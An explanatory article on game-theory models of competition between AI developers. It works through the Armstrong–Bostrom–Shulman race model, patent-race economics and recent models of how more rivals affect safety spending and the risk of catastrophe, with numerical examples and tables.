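# Does competition between AI developers make them less careful? The game theory and the evidence

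## What does it mean to model AI development as a race?

A race model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a small mathematical model of rivalry between developers, the teams, firms or laboratories competing to build powerful AI. Each developer chooses between working fast and working safely, and a developer that gets ahead earns more than one that falls behind. Researchers use these models to study whether competition leads developers to accept more danger than they would without rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal one in 2013. The players are usually companies, though in some models they are states, typically the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the common term "race to the bottom" for the feared outcome, in which companies or states put rapid development ahead of safety.

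### Speed, reward and shared harm

Race models assume that the staff, computing power and time a developer spends on testing a system, or on studying how it fails, are not available for making the next system more capable. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues (2019) give safe developers a speed of 1 and an extra cost, while developers who skip safety procedures avoid the cost and move faster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives two countries a choice between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, lets each firm set its speed anywhere between a full stop and a maximum. In that model, danger begins when the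 most capable system passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a fixed rate that firms cannot change, so they can only limit their own speed while it rises.

The trade-off between safety and speed may not hold for every kind of safety work. Customers may pay more for a reliable system, and a firm that expects lawsuits has reason to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome of competition in general. Race models therefore apply to the safety work that slows development, and how much of it does so is an empirical question.

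Abraham and colleagues list influence over technical standards, access to new markets, and strategic and military advantage as rewards for being first. For a company, the usual reward is market share. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

If a disaster strikes everyone, the developer that caused it bears only part of the loss, and a self-interested developer will weigh only that part. Economists call a harm that falls on other people an externality. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with more ordinary harms, many of which fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to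 prevent them.

Some models have no such gap. In Han and colleagues' model, the risk is private, falling only on the developer that skips safety. Fudenberg and Koh model a shared disaster but count only the profits that the two firms would lose. They note that firms would restrain themselves more easily if they also weighed the losses to society.

### Games, equilibria and contests

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Such an outcome would last once the players reached it, but it can be bad for all of them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that an equilibrium does not predict what a given rival will do.

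A contest is a game in which players spend effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. In the simplest kind, a player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so a developer supplying 60 units out of 100 wins 60 per cent of the time. Contests differ in decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the most decisive contests, the highest score always wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model as using this rule.

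### Two firms and a disaster

In a hypothetical example, two firms each choose to work safely or fast. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other and they get 5 each. If only one works fast, it gets 8 and the safe firm gets 2. A disaster would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 0 if both firms work safely, 0.3 if one works fast, and 0.5 if both do.

A firm's expected payoff is its reward multiplied by the chance that no disaster occurs. Against a safe rival, going fast gives 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is more than the 5 from staying safe. Against a fast rival, going fast gives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while staying safe gives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so both firms race, and each expects 2.5 instead of the 5 it would expect if both stayed safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to race.

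The same numbers show the hazard externality. A firm that abandons mutual safety gains 0.6, while its rival loses 3.6, of which 3 is lost business and 0.6 is exposure to disaster (0.3 × 2). The loss from disaster looks small because the example leaves out the public. If outsiders also stand to lose 100 in a disaster, they lose an average of 30 from the firm's choice, but the firm's own payoffs stay the same.

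Now make racing more dangerous, with probabilities of 0.5 for one fast firm and 0.6 for two.

| Choices | No disaster | Expected, at risks of 0.3 and 0.5 | Expected, at risks of 0.5 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One fast, one safe | 8 and 2 | 5.6 and 1.4 | 4 and 1 |
| Both fast | 5 each | 2.5 each | 2 each |

A firm with a safe rival now expects 0.5 × 8 = 4 from going fast, less than the 5 it gets by staying safe, so mutual safety is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm with a fast rival expects 0.4 × 5 = 2 from going fast and 0.5 × 2 = 1 from staying safe. This is a coordination game, which writers on AI also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. A firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or fast, both choices give it 3 on average. If it thinks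 the rival is more likely to be safe, staying safe is the better choice.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the risk from a single fast firm passes 0.375, the point at which 8 × 0.625 equals 5. Oddly, this means two selfish firms can sustain restraint only with the more dangerous technology. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be safe is worth little unless someone can enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it. In a coordination game, each firm wants to keep the promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so both need reasons for that trust.

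### The dispute over which game it is

To say that anyone who slows down will lose too much is, in effect, to call AI development a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject that view of states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They argue that its supporters may overrate what the winner gets, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at a coordination game for a different reason. They argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, endangers the racing states so badly that each would prefer to hold back if the other did.

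Abraham and colleagues refer to the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but their result depends on how the benefits of being first compare with the perceived risks of acceleration. When the benefits are greater, countries are more likely to accelerate. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The single-round version of their model also assumes that exactly one of the two countries is certain to develop AGI. Under that assumption, holding back can make AGI less risky but can't prevent it, which removes one of the main reasons a cautious government might stop.

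Much of this disagreement is about how bad a disaster is for the player making the choice, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which game is being played. The invented example gave a disaster a value of zero, as though the firm merely went out of business. Suppose instead that the owners count it as a loss, and that the risks are the milder 0.3 and 0.5 used earlier. At a loss of 2, going fast against a safe rival yields 5.6 − 0.3 × 2 = 5, the same as staying safe. Above 2, staying safe is the better response to a safe rival, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Above 5.5, staying safe is better even against a rival that races.

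In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the system, and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Depending on these values, both states race, both pause, they face a coordination game, or the leader pauses while the laggard races on for a chance to overtake. The last outcome cannot arise between two identical firms. Mutual racing predominates when the states are nearly level, and doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable widens the range of conditions under which states pause. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of expert opinion, and Roussel and colleagues treat it as highly uncertain. The states' behaviour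 in the model depends on how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do, whether or not they are right.

A race can also be what game theorists call a deadlock, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, and both do better when both race than when both are careful. People who think disaster very unlikely may have this in mind. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock. A player earns 2 when both players are unsafe and only 1 when both are safe, and unsafe play earns more against either choice by the other player. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, as private risk builds up. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so they do worse than the safe players once the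 risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

AI development also probably doesn't have to be modeled as a single game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It treats brinkmanship as Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but would rather yield than collide. Which game applies depends on the sizes of the risk, the prize and the loss, not just on the existence of rivalry. Those sizes have to come from outside the model.

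### What came from patent races

Economists were modelling races before the worry about AI arose. In the 1970s and 1980s, they studied firms racing for a patent, where the first to make a discovery takes the prize. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, each firm pays a sum at the outset, and a larger sum buys a higher chance of success at every moment. When more firms enter, each invests less, but the discovery arrives sooner because more of them are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, kept most of this set-up but let firms pay as they go until one wins. In their model, more rivals make each firm spend at a higher rate, because a crowded race ends earlier and the firm pays that rate for less time. Whether competition speeds each firm up or slows it down therefore depends on a seemingly minor assumption about when firms pay.

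Later models let firms watch each other's progress. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise found that both firms in a two-stage race work harder if the follower catches up. The evidence for this pattern is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo) tested the Harris and Vickers model in the laboratory. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) points to laggards who fought back, including Celera Genomics, which began the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog. By Doraszelski's account, Celera beat the Human Genome Project with a draft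 in 2000, even though the project had sped up in response. In his own model, where past research keeps its value, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, and competition is not always most intense when the two are level.

The worst outcome of a patent race is waste, as in Loury's model, where firms duplicate one another's work and spend more than society would want, but the invention still arrives and the losers lose only money. AI race models keep the prize and the rivalry but add the risk of a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model this risk as a hazard rate, the rate at which disaster occurs given that it has not yet occurred. The rate rises as the most capable system moves further beyond the safety threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

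### Three meanings of "more competition"

In these models, competition can increase in three ways. There can be more developers (the number is usually written N). The developers can be closer together, so that a little extra speed is more likely to change who wins. Or the prize can be larger relative to what the losers get. In the two-firm example with the higher risks, raising the lone fast firm's reward from 8 to 11 gives it an expected payoff of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, more than the 5 it gets when both firms are safe. This turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the number of firms hasn't changed.

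The number of developers (N), the gap at the front, and the size of the prize can change separately. A start-up that enters far behind the leaders raises N without changing the gap. A follower that catches up closes the gap without changing N, and a forecast of a bigger market enlarges the prize without changing either.

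## How does the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model work?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. The model has separate parameters for the number of teams, how far apart their abilities are likely to be, and how much a team loses when a rival wins. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models extend the model or replace one of its assumptions.

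### Capability, safety and the prize

In the model, N teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number that represents its talent, money and other resources. Every value from 0 to a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It would lose to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4.

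The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. This could mean extinction, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that the same payoffs would fit severe damage to infrastructure that led governments to ban the technology, as long as all the firms lost equally.

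Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory relative to a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, at 0.4 it considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it considers the two equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The higher the maximum capability μ, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a team with no capability can draw level with the strongest possible team by dropping half of its precautions, provided the strong team keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, dropping all precautions closes only a fifth of the gap.

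In the model, a team that wins without taking any precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by winning. Racing teams therefore usually take some precautions, even though these slow them down. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about the book's brief description of the race, which seems to treat precautions only as a drawback. If they were only a drawback, no team would take any, with or without competitors.

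Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in safety levels. The model does not represent time, but they suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others. Because the equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three different assumptions about that knowledge.

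### When no team knows any capability

In the first case, teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, treat this case as a lower limit on what teams know, because real competitors probably have some understanding of how to build the technology.

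Since the teams are identical, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/N. We can find s by working out what one team would gain and lose by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut changes the winner only if the team was behind its best rival by less than ε. Every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

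The loss comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins these with probability 1/N, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, so the expected loss is ε/N. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/μ = 1/N, which gives s = μ/(eN).

If the formula gives more than 1, safety is 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN) when μ is less than eN, and zero otherwise.

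With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. It wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But complete safety isn't an equilibrium, because a team that cut its safety by a small amount ε would gain about ε from winning more often and lose only about ε/2 from the risk that its AI fails. This is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options.

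In this version of the model, the number of rivals affects only the loss a team expects from cutting safety. With more rivals, each team is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be. Extra rivals don't make a cut in safety any more likely to win the race.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its level of safety based on x. In equilibrium, the most capable team has the highest score, because if extra capability lowered a team's chance of winning, the team would do better to discard some of it. A team therefore wins when all of its N − 1 rivals have capabilities below x, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(N−1).

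The solution turns out to be a straight line, so suppose that each team's safety is proportional to its capability, s = kx, and look for k. A rival with capability y scores y − ky, or (1 − k)y. A team that cuts its safety by ε adds ε to its own score, which is enough to overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. The chance that its best rival lies in that narrow band is:

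(N − 1)x^(N−2)/μ^(N−1) × ε/(1 − k).

As before, overtaking that rival is worth es, and the loss is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, (x/μ)^(N−1). Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling what they have in common leaves:

e × kx × (N − 1)/(1 − k) = x, so k = 1/(eN − e + 1).

A team's safety is therefore s = x/(eN − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The maximum capability μ does not appear in this formula, so a team's choice depends on its own capability but not on how capable a rival could be.

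Weak teams take the most risk. With one rival and e = 0.5, the formula becomes s = x/1.5. A team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, a team with 1.2 chooses 0.8, and a team with 1.5 or more takes no risk. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, so its own carelessness is likely to matter. Cutting safety matters less for a weak team because it usually loses whatever it does.

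Armstrong and colleagues calculate the probability of disaster by averaging 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities. A team becomes completely safe at capability D = eN − e + 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μN/((N + 1)D) when μ is below D, and D^N/((N + 1)μ^N) when μ is D or more.

### When every team knows every capability

If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the result depends on Δ (delta), the leader's advantage over the second team. In equilibrium the leader wins with a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least e. This is the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake the leader.

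If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. A victory at that level is worth about s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses exactly Δ/e.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to go just below 0.2 to overtake it, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2. Accepting defeat gives the second team 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying to win. If the leader had chosen 0.6 instead, the second team could have won with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then have been worth just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing.

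The second team never wins, but it still determines how safe the winner is. In this example, the second team's equilibrium safety level is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. The leader wins ties, but it would lose the race if it took any more precautions. The same calculation works for other values, with the second team choosing a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e.

Among N randomly chosen capabilities, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(N + 1). When μ is below e, no lead is large enough for complete safety, and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(N + 1)). When μ is e or more, the leader is sometimes completely safe, and the formula gains an extra term:

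1 − μ/(e(N + 1)) + (μ − e)^(N+1)/(e(N + 1)μ^N).

### What changes μ and e

Raising μ or lowering e reduces the risk, whatever the teams know. As μ approaches zero, capability hardly affects who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to abandon its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes μ, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. They see more room to reduce enmity (e) by building trust between groups or nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

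Enmity can also fall because firms come to see a disaster as worse, even if they become no friendlier to each other. The model sets victory at 1 and disaster at 0, so e is the loss from coming second as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. In the earlier two-firm example, the winner got 8, the loser got 2, and a disaster left both with nothing. Coming second was 6 worse than winning and a disaster was 8 worse, so e was 6/8, or 0.75. If the firms' owners came to value a disaster at −4 instead of 0, it would be 12 worse than winning, and e would fall to 6/12, or 0.5.

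A transfer from winners can have the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a commitment by each firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that firms compete for a smaller private prize. Suppose they pledge half, and each firm regards the donated money as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then acts like one of about 0.31. With all capabilities known and a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.51, even after the donation, because its AI is much more likely to work. The pledge has to be credible, though, and it might be hard to enforce against a firm that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

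### What happens when more teams join

The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams and then with five, worked out from the formulas.

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50%, then 80% | 0%, then 60% | 0% for both |
| Only their own | 67%, then 83% | 56%, then 72% | 3.0%, then 1.3% |
| All capabilities | 67%, then 83% | 42%, then 67% | 9.7%, then 22% |

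Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate μ or e for AI, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts. Which state of knowledge is most dangerous also depends on μ and e.

With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity removes the risk when no team knows any team's capability, but only reduces it from 67 to 56 per cent when each team knows its own. In the second case, lower enmity makes strong teams raise their safety by more than weak teams do, which brings their scores closer together. A team that cuts safety slightly is then more likely to overtake its rival, which offsets part of the benefit of lower enmity.

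In most of the table, adding teams makes disaster more likely. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less reason to guard against its own mistakes. When every team knows all the capabilities, adding teams usually shrinks the leader's lead. The average lead falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

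The exception is the race in which teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only low-capability teams take risks in this race, and that they are less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, a team in a two-team race takes risks if its capability is below 1.5, which is true of 30 per cent of teams. Such a team can win only if its rival is also below 1.5, and the chance that both teams are below 1.5 is 9 per cent. The winner's AI then causes a disaster a third of the time on average, so the total risk is 3 per cent.

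With five teams, the capability needed for complete safety rises to 3, so 60 per cent of teams now take risks. But the winner is a risk-taker only if all five teams fall below 3, which happens 7.8 per cent of the time. Even then, the best of the five tends to be close to 3, so its AI causes a disaster only a sixth of the time. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 1.3 per cent.

Every team that takes any risk in the five-team race is less careful than it would be against one rival. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 against one rival and 0.4 against four. The five-team race is still safer overall, but only because the teams that take risks rarely win.

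The reversal also holds in fewer cases than the comparison of two teams with five might imply. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, and at that point the risk with two teams is already only about 5 per cent. The benefit also does not last as more teams enter. At μ = 5, the same formula gives its lowest risk, 1.25 per cent, with four teams. The risk rises to 4.8 per cent with eight teams, 17 per cent with ten and 55 per cent with twenty. This is because the capability needed for complete safety rises with the number of teams, until even the strongest team cannot reach it and the winner is certain to have cut corners.

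Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help. They think splitting teams up could help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### The assumptions that produce these results

In the model, the team in the lead is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck and a weaker team may make the discovery first. The assumption matters most when all capabilities are known, because the second team can then calculate exactly how many precautions it must drop to win, and the leader how much safety it can keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a lead only improves a team's odds of winning, and find that this can change whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

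The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as true by definition, because a careless team that produces a disastrous AI before anyone else finishes has won the race. The assumption makes sense if the first powerful AI determines everything that follows. It fits less well if several firms end up running systems of similar strength, any of which could do serious harm. In an extension of their own model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, and the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of responsibility grows. Safety is then partly a public good, something every team benefits from whether or not it has contributed, and each team is tempted to leave the precautions to others.

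Each team chooses its safety level once. It can't add precautions after an alarming test result, or respond when it sees a rival taking fewer precautions. Nor can it build a reputation for keeping its word, or punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could model the race as it unfolds, but say their simple model gives useful insights without this.

In the model, no team enters or leaves the race, and the number of teams doesn't affect how capable each one is. Going from two teams to five therefore adds three that are as likely to be highly capable as the first two, as if researchers and computing power were unlimited. Real entrants often hire from existing firms and compete with them for the same chips. If five teams had to share the resources of two, the best of them might be weaker than either of the original pair. The reversal might then not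 occur, because it depends on a larger field producing a stronger winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, cites a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the industry among more firms shifts more of that pool towards speed.

Finally, each unit of safety in the model lowers a team's performance by one unit, which excludes precautions that leave performance unchanged or improve it. The researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, suggested that safety and capability might improve together for AI designed to work closely with people over long periods. He thought the model was probably too simple to match reality and was most useful for examining assumptions and prompting richer models.

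## Why would more developers make each one less careful?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every extra team brings its own resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed total of resources among more firms. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives each new developer its own computing power, but assumes that the danger from the whole industry at any given pace stays the same however many developers there are. In the last two models, adding developers makes each one put more of its resources into speed. Neither of these working papers has been peer reviewed.

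Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published their paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which generally limits the full text to subscribers. The public abstract and a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, give the results but not the equations.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Each firm in this model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure danger by the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe once someone has built AGI. When more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its portion into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and the conditional risk is higher.

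Suppose, hypothetically, that the pool holds 120 units of staff and computing power. If two firms have 60 units each and put half into speed, each has 30 left for safety. If four firms have 30 units each and put two-thirds into speed, each has only 10 left for safety, and the industry's total for speed rises from 60 units to 80.

Part of that fall comes from each firm being half the size, rather than from incentives. Even if the four firms had kept to an even division, each would have had only 15 units for safety. How much the fall matters depends on whether firms share their safety research. If they keep it to themselves, the winner's AI has a third as much safety work behind it as it would have had with two firms. If they publish it, the relevant figure is the industry total, which falls from 60 to 40.

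According to UChicago Harris, a firm that could convincingly commit to more caution should lead its rivals to slow down as well.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

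For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 20. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, building AGI is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the risk is 40 per cent, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it at the same risk, the firm expects −8 from standing aside. Winning is still 6 better than losing, so the firm races anyway. The value of building AGI turns negative when the risk passes one in three. If the risk rises with the number of firms, the critical market size is the number of firms that pushes the risk above one in three.

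*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options theory, a way of valuing investments that counts the benefit of waiting. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition drives firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This goes against the idea from nuclear deterrence that players will hold back if the shared catastrophe is bad enough.

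In the two-firm example at the start, a large enough loss from disaster made a firm stay safe even against a racing rival, because its restraint cut the risk from 50 to 30 per cent. In the AGI example, however, standing aside does not change the risk. Much of the disagreement about whether fear of disaster will slow developers is therefore about how much danger one of them can remove by stopping. A small firm among ten can probably remove very little, but a leader far ahead of the others might delay AGI by years.

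More hopefully, a negative value also means that a firm would stop if it knew all its rivals had. At a risk of 40 per cent, it would get 0 by stopping and −2 by carrying on alone. At 20 per cent, it would carry on alone and collect 4. In the example, firms above the critical size therefore face a coordination game, though a single rival that keeps going is enough to restart the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the conditional risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. More resources can reduce the risk in a smaller market, because developers spend some of them on safety, but they increase it in a larger one. If the risk depends on how much a firm spends on safety, firms in the larger market must be putting all of their extra resources into speed and moving some of their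 existing safety spending there as well.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To follow that advice, a regulator would need to know which side of the cutoff the industry is on, but neither the abstract nor the university's summary gives a number for the cutoff.

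UChicago Harris uses the model to explain why company leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. These leaders may also believe that their own firm would build AGI more safely than its rivals, which would give them a reason to race even if nobody gained commercially from winning.

### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. A lab can't cut its safety research to gain time, so being less careful in this model means going faster.

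Delay lowers risk by letting labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it raises risk by adding months in which they run dangerous systems. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. If labs learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative, and no lab would slow down, with or without rivals.

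In the model, a catastrophe wipes out every lab. Otherwise, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive a lead is. At κ = 0, chance alone decides who wins. Labs also discount the future at a rate r per month.

Suppose N labs are moving at the same pace and one of them considers arriving slightly earlier. Per month saved, its gains and losses as a fraction of what it stands to receive are as follows:

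- It gains r, because it receives its reward sooner.
- Its chance of winning, now 1/N, rises by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's expected reward, Π/N + B, gives a gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).
- It loses V/N, because its own research produces one Nth of the industry's hazard.

In equilibrium the gains equal the loss:

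V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least this high. Discounting adds r to the hurdle, the contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, and the hazard externality adds (N − 1)r because each lab ignores the danger to the other N − 1 labs.

With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B, the value of a lab's business. If B is 1, each lab expects 3 × 1/3 + 1 = 2. A lab that falls a month behind sees its chance of winning drop from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent, which lowers its expected value by 2.5 per cent, to about 1.95. Discounting brings the total loss to 2.75 per cent. But the lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The value of a month therefore has to be three times as large as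 the loss, about 8.3 per cent, before the lab is willing to wait.

At that level, one lab's delay would raise everyone's chance of survival from 25 to about 25.7 per cent. If all three waited together, none would fall behind and each would lose only the 0.25 per cent from discounting. A common rule therefore leads to a much slower pace in the model.

### Two, three and four labs

Changing N gives the results in the table. The parts of the hurdle follow from the formula, and the other columns are Gan's calculations.

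| Labs | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Extra rivals hardly change the reward for speed, although the contest column makes the increase look large. A month's lead is worth 2.5 per cent of what a lab expects to receive when there are two labs, 2.75 per cent when there are three, and 2.7 per cent when there are four. But the share of the danger that one lab can remove by waiting falls from a half to a third and then to a quarter. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams that know nothing about capabilities works in much the same way.

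This result depends on Gan's assumption that if everyone keeps to the same pace, a new lab adds no hazard and the existing hazard is divided among more labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may do less research as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

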